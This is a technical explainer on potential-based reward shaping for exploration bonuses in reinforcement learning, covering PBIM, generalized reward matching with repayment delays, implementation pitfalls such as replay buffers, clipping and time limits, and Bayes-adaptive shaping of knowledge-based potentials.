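The argument holds even if the designer doesn't fix the repayment schedule beforehand. PBIM's schedule depends on when the episode ends, which the agent partly controls. A program could even collect repayments whenever the agent enters a new room, as long as it collects the rest at the last step. However, Forbes and colleagues define m by step numbers alone, and all the schedules in their experiments repay each bonus all at once.

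### Repaying after a fixed delay

Those schedules have a single parameter, the delay D (distinct from the debt Dₜ). The agent repays each bonus D steps after receiving it, or at the last step of the episode if that comes sooner. With D = 0, it repays every bonus immediately, so the converted bonus is always zero, which is safe but useless. With D = N−1 or more, the agent repays every bonus at the last step, and the result is PBIM.

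For the four-step episode from the PBIM example, with γ = 0.9, the possible delays give these converted bonuses:

| Step | Bonus F | D = 0 | D = 1 | D = 2 | D = 3 (PBIM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.611 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.306 | −0.985 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0 | −0.278 | −0.895 | −2.267 |
| Discounted total | 1.744 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the D = 1 column, the agent receives 1 at step 0. At step 1 it receives 0.5 and repays 1/0.9, for a net of −0.611. At step 2 it receives 0.25 and repays 0.5/0.9. At the last step it repays 0.25/0.9, and the final bonus of 0.125 cancels because the agent would receive and repay it at the same moment. Discounted to the start, the four net amounts are 1, −0.55, −0.2475 and −0.2025, which add up to zero.

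Anyone implementing the paper's schedule should check its condition for the end of the episode. The last step is N−1, so the agent can repay a bonus from step t′ on time only if its due date, t′ + D, is at most N−1. Bonuses from step N−D onwards would fall due after the episode ends, so the agent must repay them at the last step. The condition should therefore be t′ ≥ N−D, but Forbes and colleagues print t′ > N−D, which leaves out the bonus from step N−D. With D = 1 in the example, the agent would keep the final bonus of 0.125, and the episode's total would be 0.091 instead of zero. If the final bonus were 10, the total would be 7.29, giving the agent a strong incentive to end its episodes in surprising states. Under the explicit reward formula that follows in the paper, the agent does repay every bonus, so the error seems to be confined to the definition of m.

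Shortening the delay greatly reduces the final repayment. In the 36-step DoorKey example (α = 0.025, γ = 0.995), where PBIM's repayment nearly cancels the goal reward, a delay of 10 leaves only the last ten bonuses to repay at the final step, about 0.26 in total, and a delay of 1 leaves a single bonus of 0.025. With D = 10, no bonus grows by more than about 5% before repayment, even if the episode runs to the time limit.

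A short delay also keeps each repayment close to the behaviour that earned the bonus, so the agent is less likely to attribute the repayment to the place where the episode happened to end. But the agent may then learn too soon that the bonus gains it nothing. Laud (2004), in *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, found on a grid world and a two-legged walking task that agents learn faster when the reward horizon, the number of decisions between an action and an informative reward, is shorter. Forbes and colleagues apply this in reverse, reasoning that a later repayment lengthens the horizon for learning that the bonus is worthless, so the bonus can guide the agent for longer.

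To repay each bonus after D steps, the program must keep a queue of the last D bonuses instead of PBIM's single running debt. As with changing potentials, it must store the amounts the agent received rather than recompute them at repayment.

### With a delay of one step, the bonus is the potential

For D = 1, the converted bonus at every step between the first and the last is

F′ₜ = Fₜ − Fₜ₋₁/γ.

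This already has the form γΦₜ₊₁ − Φₜ, with the potential

Φₜ = Fₜ₋₁/γ.

The potential at each step is thus the bonus the agent has just received, divided by γ. Forbes and colleagues give Φₜ = Fₜ/γ, which is one step too late for their own definition of shaping. Φ₀ is zero because the agent has received nothing at the start. Φ_N is zero because the last step subtracts any bonus not yet repaid, which agrees with Grześ's rule for terminal states.

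With a novelty bonus, the agent gains when it moves to a more novel state and loses when it moves to a more familiar one. In the DoorKey tally, an agent that steps from a tile on its third visit to a fresh tile receives α − α/(3γ), about two thirds of α. An agent that turns in place on a fresh tile receives α/2 − α/γ, a loss of about half of α, whereas it would receive α/2 under the plain tally.

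NovelD, another exploration bonus, resembles this conversion, but its bonuses do not cancel. *Improving Intrinsic Exploration with Language Abstractions* (2022) describes NovelD as rewarding the rise in novelty from one state to the next and replacing any fall with zero, so the agent is not penalized for returning to familiar states. In the D = 1 conversion those penalties are the repayments, and without them policy invariance is no longer guaranteed.

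### A small charge for staying somewhere novel

A delay of one step creates a problem of its own. Neighbouring states often have similar bonuses, especially when the bonus comes from a network such as RND. If Fₜ and Fₜ₋₁ are both about F, the converted bonus is

F − F/γ = −((1−γ)/γ) F.

The reward for staying in place is negative whenever F is positive, and more negative where F is larger. An agent receives a positive reward when it enters a novel region and a small negative reward for each step it stays there.

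The charge works like interest on a loan. When the agent enters the region, it receives F, and one step later it must repay F/γ. If it is still in the region, it also receives a new bonus of F, so it loses only the difference. When it leaves, it repays F/γ with no new bonus. The discounted sum from entry through exit is zero, however long the agent stays. For example, in front of a noisy television with a steady bonus of 0.02 and γ = 0.99, the agent receives 0.02 once and then loses about 0.0002 for each step it stays.

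Müller and Kudenko (2025) describe the same effect in ordinary shaping in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, so GRM did not introduce it. Wherever the potential is positive, a move that raises it by less than ((1−γ)/γ)Φ(s) still gives a negative shaping reward. For the D = 1 conversion with γ = 0.99, novelty must therefore rise by more than about 1% in a single step for the shaping reward to be positive.

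A longer delay D before repayment does not remove the per-step penalty. Suppose the bonus stays at F throughout a region, with D = 10 and γ = 0.99. The agent first collects F for ten steps with nothing to repay, then receives F − F/γ^D per step. This is about −0.106F, about ten times the penalty for D = 1.

### A small reward for staying somewhere dull

Normalisation reduces the charge. As in PBIM, the program subtracts the mean bonus F̄ from every bonus before converting it. Where the bonus stays near F, the agent then receives

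(F − F̄) − (F − F̄)/γ = ((1−γ)/γ)(F̄ − F).

Where novelty is above average, the result is still negative but smaller than before. Forbes and colleagues estimate that normalisation cuts the bias by a factor of about ten. That holds where F is within about 10% of the mean, but where F is twice the mean, normalisation only halves the bias.

Where F is below the mean, the sign flips, and the agent receives a small positive reward for every step it spends in a place with little novelty. If the nearest novelty is several steps away, the agent is rewarded immediately for staying put but only later for reaching something new. The reward for staying put also cancels over the episode, but the agent has to unlearn its preference for doing so.

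With D = 1, normalisation amounts to subtracting the constant F̄/γ from every potential except those at the start and end. Müller and Kudenko studied such shifts in general and found that they affect learning but leave the optimal policies unchanged. The effect depends on how the shaped rewards compare with the agent's initial value estimates. An agent whose estimates all start at zero will raise its estimate of any action that brings a positive reward, including standing still in a dull corner.

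One of their experiments shows how sensitive learning can be to such constants. On a 25-by-25 grid, they used the optimal values V* as the potential, the best guidance a potential of this kind could give. Agents with initial estimates of −1 or 1 had not converged after 100,000 training steps. Agents with initial estimates of 0 converged quickly but took much longer to settle, and changing the estimates to 0.01 removed that delay. The experiment used ordinary shaping with a table of values, so the numbers do not apply to a neural network with a novelty bonus.

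They also warn that the shift does not apply at the end of the episode, because the terminal potential has to stay at zero, so the last step makes up the difference. In the normalised D = 1 conversion, this adds F̄/γ to the final reward however the episode ends, even if the agent runs out of time or falls off a cliff. This hardly matters with a mean bonus of 0.02 and a goal reward of 1, but with a large mean the agent may at first learn to end episodes anywhere it can.

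Forbes and colleagues use the two biases to explain why, in their DoorKey results, normalisation helped the D = 1 conversion at γ = 0.995 but hurt it at γ = 0.99. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and the formulas do not clearly support it. Both biases contain the factor (1−γ)/γ, which is about 0.010 at γ = 0.99 and 0.005 at γ = 0.995. The per-step penalty for staying somewhere novel is therefore smaller in the setting where it supposedly did more harm. Over an unlimited stay, the penalty adds up to F/γ, which is nearly the same in both settings. Something else may have contributed, such as the greater difficulty of learning from a distant reward.

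### Which rewards can a matching function produce?

Forbes and colleagues also prove an equivalence theorem: GRM and optimality-preserving potential-based shaping describe the same set of rewards.

One half of the proof shows that every GRM reward is a difference of potentials. The potential used in the proof is a double sum over bonuses and repayments plus an arbitrary constant term. When that term is zero, the potential equals the outstanding debt. The debt follows the same step-by-step rule as in the PBIM code, and solving that rule for the reward gives F′ₜ = γ·debtₜ₊₁ − debtₜ. The debt is zero at the start and end, and contains only past bonuses in between. For D = 1, the debt is Fₜ₋₁/γ, the potential given above. For PBIM, the debt differs from the earlier potential −Uₜ by U₀/γ^t, but this difference cancels in γΦₜ₊₁ − Φₜ, so both potentials give the same rewards.

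The other half is to find a bonus and a schedule that produce a given potential-based reward. Almost any schedule works, and the bonuses can be calculated one at a time. With D = 1, for example, each bonus is the desired reward plus 1/γ times the previous bonus. For a general schedule, the calculation divides by 1 − m(t, t), so the proof excludes schedules in which the agent repays a bonus in full the moment it receives it.

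At the last step, however, the agent can only repay the last bonus immediately, so m(N−1, N−1) must be 1 and the division fails. As a result, the two sets are not quite identical. GRM rewards always have a discounted total of zero, but ordinary shaping with a starting potential of 5 and a terminal potential of 0 has a total of −5, which no matching function can produce. Adding 5 to the first reward removes the difference without changing any decision, because no action can affect the starting potential. The theorem therefore holds up to amounts the agent cannot influence, which is enough for policy invariance.

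The proof also shows that the schedule and the bonus are interchangeable. In the four-step example, PBIM turns the bonuses 1, 0.5 and 0.25 into the rewards 1, 0.5, 0.25 and −2.267. A delay of one step produces the same rewards from the bonuses 1, 1.611 and 2.040. The second reward is 1.611 − 1/0.9 = 0.5, and the last is −2.040/0.9 = −2.267. These new bonuses are running totals of the original ones, where each total is the previous total divided by 0.9, plus the next original bonus. A designer who always used D = 1 could therefore reach every reward in the set by changing the bonus.

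For the same reason, the theorem doesn't help in choosing m. All valid schedules are equally safe and differ only in how quickly an agent learns from them. Forbes and colleagues give no general rule for choosing a good one and say that the choice should fit the environment, so D becomes another setting to tune. The set also doesn't contain every safe reward. Bahrpeyma describes ADOPS, a later method by several of the same researchers, which corrects a bonus using the agent's own value estimates and doesn't need the bonus to cancel.

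## What exactly is guaranteed, and on what assumptions?

PBIM and GRM provably convert an exploration bonus without changing the optimal policies. The proof requires a condition on the potential and an assumption about the bonus, both of which the usual exploration bonuses satisfy in theory. In practice, some routine features of learning software can break the cancellation that the proof relies on without causing a visible error.

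### The boundary condition

From step t to the end of an episode, shaping rewards add up to γ^(N−t)Φ_N − Φₜ, whatever the potential is. Forbes and colleagues turn this into a test. Shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged if

E[γ^(N−t)Φ_N − Φₜ] does not depend on the action aₜ, for every t from 0 to N−1.

Here E is the average over everything that can happen after the action, including the agent's later choices and chance events in the environment. If the condition holds, shaping adds the same number to the value of every action available at step t, so the best action does not change.

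The original theorem and Grześ's rule for terminal states both remove the first term and leave the second term, which the current action cannot change. In PBIM, both terms depend on the current action. The condition allows this as long as the two dependences cancel.

One can prove that they do from a single fact, that the discounted converted bonuses of an episode sum to zero. Split the sum at step t:

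(F′₀ + γF′₁ + … + γ^(t−1)F′ₜ₋₁) + γ^t (F′ₜ + γF′ₜ₊₁ + … + γ^(N−1−t)F′_(N−1)) = 0.

The second bracket is the bonus return still to come. Solving for it gives

F′ₜ + γF′ₜ₊₁ + … + γ^(N−1−t)F′_(N−1) = −Σ γ^(n−t) F′ₙ, summed over n from 0 to t−1.

For PBIM the right-hand side is −Dₜ, the negative of the debt, which the action at step t cannot change. Therefore

Q′ = Q − Dₜ

for every action, whatever policy the agent follows afterwards. Forbes and colleagues reach the same result through the potentials. Anyone checking their proof should know that the first sum has the exponent n where it needs n − t, a misprint that doesn't affect the conclusion.

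### What a zero total guarantees by itself

If the converted bonuses sum to zero in every possible episode, their expected sum is zero under every policy. Each policy therefore has the same value from the start of an episode with or without the converted bonus, so adding the bonus preserves the ranking of all policies.

Converting the bonus doesn't change which of the policies available to an agent is best, however those policies are restricted. This is useful because real agents can rarely reach an optimal policy. A neural network can represent only some policies, and the DoorKey agent has to act based on a 7-by-7 view of the grid.

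This argument holds even if a bonus depends on what the agent does later, provided that the program cancels each bonus exactly. But it only compares the total rewards of whole episodes. Most learning algorithms judge an action only by the rewards that follow it, so episode totals alone don't establish the guarantee for them.

### Why later actions must not change earlier bonuses

The future-agnostic assumption covers this gap by requiring that the bonus Fₜ not depend on any action after step t, though it may depend on aₜ and everything earlier.

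Suppose a program assigns its bonuses after the episode ends, and gives step 0 a bonus of 1 if the agent chose action A at step 1 and 0 if it chose B. The episode has three steps, γ is 0.9, and A leads to 0.5 more task reward than B, counted from step 1. PBIM subtracts the bonus at step 2, so the discounted total of the bonuses is zero either way, and a comparison of whole episodes favours A. But a learner that evaluates the choice at step 1 counts only what comes afterwards. If the agent chose A, the learner counts the subtraction of 1/0.9² at step 2, worth −1.11 from step 1, but not the bonus at step 0 that offsets it. A then looks 0.61 worse than B, and the agent wrongly learns to prefer B.

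Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, note that such retroactive bonuses violate the assumption. The main example in the literature is empowerment, a bonus for states where the agent's actions strongly influence what happens next. It is usually measured as the mutual information between the agent's actions and future states, which is how much you can infer about either from the other. Forbes and colleagues exclude most empowerment bonuses because they make a state's value depend partly on what the agent does after reaching it.

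How the program computes the bonus probably matters more than what the bonus is called. If the program estimates empowerment from the actions the agent goes on to take, a later action can change an earlier bonus, as in the example. The proof holds if the program instead uses a model trained on past data and fixes the bonus when the agent arrives at a state, because no later action can then change it.

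### What the guarantee leaves open

As Bahrpeyma points out, policy invariance does not determine whether a changing potential speeds up or slows down learning. Forbes and colleagues correctly write that an agent that has converged to an optimal policy cannot "hack" the converted reward. But an agent stuck in front of a noisy television has not converged to one, and the theorem does not establish when it will leave.

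Another limit is that the equation Q′ = Q − Dₜ describes an agent that knows the debt, Dₜ. Many agents estimate values with a critic, a network that may see only the current observation. They also tend to learn before the episode ends by bootstrapping, which means adding the reward from one or a few steps to the critic's estimate for the state they have reached.

Suppose two corridors lead to the same room. The novel one gives a bonus of 1 and the familiar one gives none. The episode ends in the room, where any bonus the agent received is subtracted (ignoring the discount). If the agent has used both corridors equally often, a critic whose only input is the room predicts a subtraction of 0.5. An agent that bootstraps after every step then values the novel corridor at 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the familiar one at −0.5, so they differ by the entire bonus, as if there had been no conversion. More training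 doesn't help. Once the agent always takes the novel corridor, the critic predicts a subtraction of 1, and the values become 0 and −1, which still differ by 1. Even if the familiar corridor led to 0.9 more task reward, the agent would still avoid it.

PPO, the learning algorithm that Burda and colleagues use with RND, combines the critic's estimates with rewards the agent receives later. A parameter λ sets the balance. If the critic's estimates are the same with and without a bonus f, and the offsetting deduction comes k steps later, then f(1 − λ^k) remains uncancelled in PPO's estimate. At λ = 0.95, the value in their experiments, this is 5% of the bonus for a delay of one step, 40% for ten steps and over 99% for a hundred. The uncancelled part is often smaller than this, because the current state may reveal how the agent got there and hence roughly how much is still to be deducted. Even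 so, this is another reason to prefer short delays.

The direct fix is to add the outstanding debt to the critic's inputs. The policy doesn't need it, because the debt never affects which action is best.

### Bonuses that depend on the learner

The RND bonus depends on the predictor's weights, which change as the agent trains, so a theorem about a fixed task may not apply. Bahrpeyma (August 2026) distinguishes five things a changing potential may depend on.

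| The potential depends on | Example | What invariance can refer to |
|---|---|---|
| Time alone | A schedule set in advance | The original states plus a clock |
| A summary of the past that is enough to predict its own next value | A belief, or a summary of visit counts | The original states plus the summary |
| The learner's internals | Value estimates, stored experience, the current policy | A process that includes those internals |
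| The full history, with no adequate summary | A rule that needs every past step | Complete histories |
| Information from after the step | One of a transition's two potentials, recomputed from later data | Nothing: the sum no longer telescopes |

Bahrpeyma warns that when a potential depends on the learner's internals, invariance in the original task "does not follow and should not be claimed". Curiosity and RND bonuses seem to fall into this category, since predicting them would require millions of network weights. Yet Bahrpeyma also credits PBIM, in the same paper, with preserving the optimal policies of the original episodic task.

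The warning is too strong for comparisons between whole policies if the conversion cancels within each episode. The converted bonuses then sum to zero, whatever the predictor's weights are and however they change during the episode. Every policy over the original states therefore keeps its original value from the start of the episode, and proving this doesn't require a description of the learner.

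Within an episode, the warning is partly right, because the value of an action with the converted bonus depends on the state and one other number, the debt Dₜ. The individual bonuses still to come depend on the weights, but their sum after repayment is −Dₜ. The state and the debt therefore determine the value exactly, although they are not enough to predict the next bonus.

PBIM's potential −Uₜ does not belong in the last row, even though it contains future bonuses, because the debt gives the same rewards and contains only past amounts.

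PBIM's potential uses the bonus return that the agent actually collects in the episode. Bahrpeyma describes it as the expected future bonus return under the current policy, a description that better fits the method of Harutyunyan and colleagues.

### Recomputing bonuses for stored experience

These guarantees assume that the learner receives the amounts the conversion produced. A simple way to check this is to add up an episode's converted bonuses as the learner receives them, discounted by the learner's own discount factor. The sum should be zero up to rounding error. This check catches most programming mistakes, but it won't detect a critic whose input omits the debt.

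Such mistakes can come from the replay buffer, a store of past transitions that many algorithms sample at random for training. Suppose the program gave the agent a bonus of 1 for a state and later subtracted it. By the time the program samples the transition, the predictor has improved and its error for that state is only 0.2. If the program recomputes the bonus but not the stored subtraction, the agent trains on a gain of 0.2 and a loss of 1 (ignoring the discount). The states that were once the most novel then carry the largest net penalties.

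The simplest fix is to store the converted bonus that the agent received. Alternatively, the program can recompute the bonuses and repayments with the same version of the predictor. PBIM needs the whole episode for this. RND with a one-step delay needs only the two observations in a transition, because one determines the new bonus and the other the repayment. Bahrpeyma draws the same distinction for potentials, noting that updating only one of a transition's two potentials breaks the telescoping, while updating both gives an ordinary fixed-potential reward for that moment.

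Neither repair gives the critic a stable target, because stored amounts come from many versions of the predictor and recomputed amounts change with every update. Bahrpeyma found no controlled study that compares the options.

### Clipping and rescaling

Some programs clip rewards to a fixed range to keep training stable. In the four-step PBIM example, the converted bonuses are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and −2.267. Clipping them to the range from −1 to 1 changes only the last, and the discounted total becomes 0.92 instead of zero. More than half of the discounted bonus from the first three steps is therefore left uncancelled. Leaving the converted bonuses unclipped avoids this. If the negative bonuses are too large for stable training, a shorter delay or a smaller exploration bonus reduces them and preserves the cancellation.

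Clipping only the task reward does not affect the cancellation, but it can change the task. Burda and colleagues clip the task reward to the range from −1 to 1 in their Atari experiments and leave the bonus unclipped. Forbes and colleagues point out that rewards of 1,000 and 2,000 then both become 1, so the agent may no longer have a reason to collect the larger one first. The guarantee would apply to the clipped game. In their experiments on Montezuma's Revenge, Forbes and colleagues instead divided the rewards by 1,000. Dividing by a fixed positive number cannot change which policies are best for the task. The agent performed significantly worse without this scaling.

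Dividing by a number that changes is riskier. Burda and colleagues divide the RND bonus by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the bonus returns, to keep its size similar across games and over time. Suppose a program does this after the conversion, and the divisor falls from 1 to 0.8 between a bonus and the later deduction meant to cancel it. An agent that received a bonus of 1 then gets a deduction of 1.25. Prediction errors tend to shrink during training, and the divisor with them, so this mistake would tend to penalise exploration.

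In its experiments, *DEIR* (2023), which proposes another exploration bonus, also subtracts a moving average from the bonus before dividing. Subtracting the average after the conversion would shift the reward at every step by an amount that is never cancelled, so the agent would gain or lose by prolonging the episode. The program should therefore normalise first and convert last, so that the amount it later cancels is calculated from the normalised bonuses.

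Even in that order, the scale of a bonus can depend slightly on later actions, which violates the future-agnostic assumption. In Burda and colleagues' procedure, the agent collects a batch of 128 steps from each copy of the game, and the program updates the standard deviation with the batch's bonuses before dividing those bonuses by it. With 128 copies, the batch holds 16,384 bonuses, so a single action has hardly any effect. Dividing by the estimate from the previous batch removes the dependence.

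### Time limits

Like DoorKey, Burda and colleagues' Atari games have a time limit. The limit is 18,000 frames, or 4,500 steps, since the agent acts on every fourth frame. When a game is cut off this way, some learning code adds the critic's estimate of the rewards the agent would have received if the task had continued. It does not add this estimate when the task really ends.

If the program doesn't subtract the accumulated bonuses at the time limit, an agent that reaches the limit keeps them all. Watching the noisy television from the earlier example then yields a discounted total of almost 2 over 640 steps, which is again more than the goal's reward of 1. If the program does subtract the bonuses but also adds a critic's estimate that includes future subtractions, it subtracts them twice.

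The fix is to subtract the accumulated bonus at every cut-off and count the bonus return after it as zero. The program can still add an estimate of the future task reward, but then it must estimate the task reward and the bonus separately.

Any bonus that has not yet been offset carries over from one training batch to the next. A game of 4,500 steps spans about 35 batches of 128 steps. Under PBIM, a bonus given in the first batch is offset in the last, so the offset can affect learning in the first batch only through the critic's estimates. In long games, it is therefore especially important for the critic's input to include the amount still to be offset.

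### A separate discount and a bonus stream that never ends

Burda and colleagues use two critic outputs, one for the task reward and one for the bonus, and add them, so each can have its own discount factor. In Montezuma's Revenge, raising the task discount from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved the agent's scores, but raising the bonus discount as well made them worse. They therefore used 0.999 for the task reward and 0.99 for the bonus.

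The deductions that cancel earlier bonuses have to grow by a factor of 1/0.99 per step, because the learner discounts bonuses by 0.99. If the program uses the task's discount of 0.999 by mistake, a deduction made 100 steps after a bonus offsets only (0.99/0.999)^100 of it, or about 40%. If instead the learner discounts bonuses by 0.999 and the program uses 0.99, the deduction offsets about two and a half times the bonus. When the two match, the bonus return is zero under its own discount, and policies rank as they do under the task reward and its discount. Using a single discount for both rewards also avoids the mismatch. In *When should agents explore?* (2021), an agent with an RND bonus uses 0.997 throughout.

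Burda and colleagues also let the bonus return continue past "game over", as if the next game were part of the same one. They argue that an agent whose future bonuses end with the game becomes too cautious to try a dangerous manoeuvre that might lead somewhere new. They keep the task reward episodic, because otherwise the agent could collect an easy reward near the start, lose on purpose and repeat.

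In exact arithmetic, the bonuses still cancel under this treatment. The next game's converted bonuses also sum to zero, so the total from step t onwards is still −Dₜ. But a program that waits for the bonus stream to end before subtracting the accumulated bonuses will never subtract them. The critic can also introduce an error early in training, when it may have learned to predict the positive bonuses at the start of a game but not yet the subtraction at the end. It then predicts a positive bonus return after every restart, which makes losing the game look attractive.

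Both problems disappear if the program makes the offsetting deduction at game over and sets the bonus return after it to zero, which is its exact value. The next game then offers no net bonus, so the original reason for the endless stream no longer applies. Burda and colleagues compared the two treatments for the unconverted RND bonus and found that agents with the endless stream explored more rooms but reached similar average scores.

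## Can novelty or knowledge itself serve as the potential?

PBIM and GRM start with a bonus and work out when to deduct it from later rewards. A designer can also start with a potential that measures how much the agent has discovered, and reward the agent only for changes in that potential. GRM with D = 1 is a simple case, because its potential is the last bonus divided by γ. In *BAMDP Shaping*, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell let the potential depend on everything the agent has observed since training began, and prove when such rewards are safe.

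### Learning as a decision problem

Suppose a slot machine has two arms. One pays 1 with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and a player with ten pulls does not know which is which. These probabilities stay fixed, but the player's beliefs about which arm is better change with each pull. At first, each arm is equally likely to be the good one, so a pull is worth 0.5 on average. If the player pulls the left arm and it pays, the probability that it is the good one rises to 0.9, and another pull of it is worth 0.9 · 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.82 on average. If it doesn't pay, a pull of the right arm is worth 0.82 instead.

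A Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP) includes this knowledge in the state. Each state is a pair ⟨s, h⟩, where s is the physical state and h is the history of all states, actions and rewards so far. The agent starts with a prior, which gives a probability to each environment it might be in, and updates these probabilities as h grows. The reward for an action and the chance of reaching each next state are both averages over the possible environments, weighted by the current probabilities.

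A policy for this process chooses an action for every possible history, so it amounts to a complete learning algorithm. The Bayes-optimal algorithm collects the most reward on average, including reward collected while still learning. In the slot machine example, each pull gives equally strong evidence about both arms, so the best player always pulls the arm that is more likely to be the good one.

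### When a bonus helps and when it misleads

Lidayan and colleagues split the optimal value of a BAMDP state into two parts:

V*(⟨s, h⟩) = [V*(⟨s, h⟩) − V*(⟨s, h₀⟩)] + V*(⟨s, h₀⟩),

where h₀ is the history at the start. The last term is the value of opportunity, which is what the physical state would be worth to an agent that had learned nothing yet. The bracket is the value of information, the extra return that the agent can expect because of what it has seen. With one pull left, a player who has seen one pull expects 0.82 instead of 0.5, so that observation is worth 0.32.

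Many learning algorithms ignore the value of information, because they evaluate each policy as if they would never revise it. In the paper's example, a caterpillar sits on a weed that gives a reward of 21 per meal. A nearby bush has a 0.1 probability of giving 150 per meal and otherwise gives nothing, and each move between the plants gives a reward of −5. With γ = 0.95, eating at the weed forever is worth 420, while moving to the bush and staying there is worth 280 on average. An algorithm that compares fixed plans therefore never visits the bush. An algorithm that allows for returning to the weed if the bush is empty values the trip at 600.

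Exploration bonuses such as count bonuses, prediction error and information gain can make up for this blind spot by raising the estimated value of going where there is something to learn. A reward for approaching a known goal instead corrects the value of opportunity.

A bonus misleads the agent when it stops tracking either value. Watching a noisy television lengthens the history, but that information has no value because it can't help the agent earn more reward. Penalties can fail in the same way. A penalty for surprise may keep a driverless taxi away from erratic drivers, but if it also covers the changing adverts in Times Square, the taxi will take pointless detours around a safe destination.

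### Turning a bonus into a BAMPF

A BAMDP potential-based shaping function, or BAMPF, is a reward of the form

F(hₜ) = γΦ(hₜ) − Φ(hₜ₋₁),

where hₜ is the previous history plus the latest step. To convert a bonus, the designer takes the quantity that the bonus is supposed to increase and uses it as Φ.

For a count bonus, Φ can be the number of distinct states the agent has visited in all of training. If that number is k, a new state gives a reward of γ(k + 1) − k and a familiar one gives γk − k. With γ = 0.99 and k = 10, these are 0.89 and −0.10. With k = 200, they are −1.01 and −2, so even a new state gives a negative reward, though it is still 0.99 higher than the reward for a familiar one.

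For information gain, Φ is the agent's certainty about the environment, measured as negative entropy. The slot-machine player's entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.469 bits after one pull. Without discounting, the reward for that pull is −0.469 − (−1) = 0.531, which is the information gained. Information gain is therefore already a difference of potentials when γ = 1. When γ is below 1, the new potential must be multiplied by γ, as in any shaping reward.

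The choice of measure matters. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) shows this with a machine whose alarm may ring once or never. At the start, the agent can either ask whether the alarm will ever ring, which turns off a display, or keep the display running. The display shows random digits and colours by a rule that the agent already knows. Over any period of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximises the paper's count bonus skips the question and keeps the display running. A bonus for surprise leads to the same choice at every discount factor.

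Viteri and colleagues also find that rewarding each change in belief can favour many small updates over more information, because changes in opposite directions add up even if the agent's beliefs end where they began. The undiscounted total of information gained does not have this defect. If there are finitely many possible environments, each with a positive prior probability, a policy that gathers strictly better evidence than another has a higher total.

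Certainty is therefore a more principled potential than a count of novel observations. But evidence about the environment may not help with the task, and Lidayan and colleagues warn that information gain can distract an agent when there are many irrelevant things to learn.

### A guarantee for whole learning algorithms

In meta-learning, an outer program, the meta-learner, adjusts a learning algorithm by trying it on many environments drawn from the prior, so that the algorithm learns well in new environments of that kind. Here only the meta-learner receives the BAMPF, and the only rewards in the inner agent's history are task rewards.

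Lidayan and colleagues prove that a BAMPF never changes which learning algorithms are optimal. The shaping rewards telescope over the inner agent's entire lifetime, leaving only −Φ(h₀), which no algorithm can affect because h₀ is the starting history. If the lifetime is infinite, Φ must grow slowly enough that discounting drives it to zero. If it is finite, the final potential must be zero, as Grześ showed for ordinary episodes. Conversely, any added reward that is not a BAMPF makes a worse algorithm look best in some process.

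The guarantee also covers imperfect algorithms. Shaping shifts every algorithm's return by the same constant, so an algorithm whose shaped return is less than ε below the best also has a task return less than ε below the best.

To test this, they used the two-armed machine with ten pulls. The meta-learner was the A2C algorithm, and the inner agent was a recurrent network, which can remember earlier pulls. The experiment compared no shaping, a BAMPF, and the BAMPF's potential given directly as a bonus, with ten runs each. The potential was the number of times the agent had pulled the first arm that paid out. They chose it because meta-learning without shaping at first produced agents that switched arms too much.

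The experiment measured regret, the expected reward that an agent loses by pulling the bad arm. Over ten pulls, always choosing the good arm gives a regret of 0, and choosing at random gives 4. With the BAMPF, the meta-learner reached low regret sooner than without shaping and still converged to the optimal strategy. With the plain bonus, it converged to an agent that kept pulling the first winning arm, and it never reached the optimal regret.

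Sticking to the first winner is a mistake only when the bad arm is the first to give a reward. With sensible play this happens about 6% of the time, so the potential usually favors the better arm. The plain bonus was also very large, because each pull of the first winner raised all later bonuses by 1, the largest reward an arm can give. A smaller plain bonus might have done less damage, but the designer would have had to find a safe size.

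### Why ordinary reinforcement learning needs another condition

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a policy that does well in one episode, and an episode covers only part of the agent's history. If an episode of N steps starts at training step t, the shaping rewards add up to

γ^N Φ(hₜ₊N) − Φ(hₜ).

The starting potential is already fixed when the episode begins, but the final potential depends on what the agent discovers. In a 50-step episode with γ = 0.99, a policy that finds three new states keeps a bonus of 0.99⁵⁰ · 3 ≈ 1.8, which is more than a goal reward of 1. The sum would still telescope over all of training, but a policy that maximises the return of this episode may not pursue the goal.

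PBIM avoids this by subtracting every bonus back out within the episode. Lidayan and colleagues consider that unsuitable for a potential that measures knowledge, because what the agent has learned keeps its value in the next episode. They object to how PBIM guides the agent, not to its safety, since it preserves the optimal policies from the first episode onwards. A BAMPF instead deliberately leaves a net reward for discoveries while there are still some to make.

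They instead require Φ to be bounded and never to fall during training. Then, for every ε > 0, there is a training step after which any policy the algorithm finds by maximising the shaped return earns within ε of the best possible task return. This is because using a policy that still gained a noticeable amount from discoveries would raise Φ, and a bounded quantity that never falls can rise noticeably only a limited number of times.

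Both conditions are necessary for this argument. If a screen never repeats a picture, a count of all the pictures ever seen has no bound, so the agent could gain reward by watching in every episode. Prediction error may be bounded, but it rises when the agent faces a noisy television and falls when the agent looks away. The agent could end each episode in front of the screen and gain reward from the increase every time.

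Lidayan and colleagues list information gain among the measures that naturally satisfy the conditions, but it needs more care because certainty can fall. If the left arm pays once and then doesn't, the player is back at even odds and Φ returns to its starting value. Using the highest certainty so far as the potential would solve this.

The theorem gives no estimate of how long the agent must train before the guarantee takes effect. The proof also assumes that all episodes have the same length. Suppose Φ stays at 5, γ is 0.99 and the time limit is 200 steps. The discounted final potential is 5 · 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.83 for an episode that ends at step 100 but 0.67 for one that runs to the limit, so the agent has a reason to end episodes early. Multiplying the final potential by γ once for every step that remains before the limit removes this incentive by making the value 0.67 for both episodes.

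### Levers, a mountain and a television

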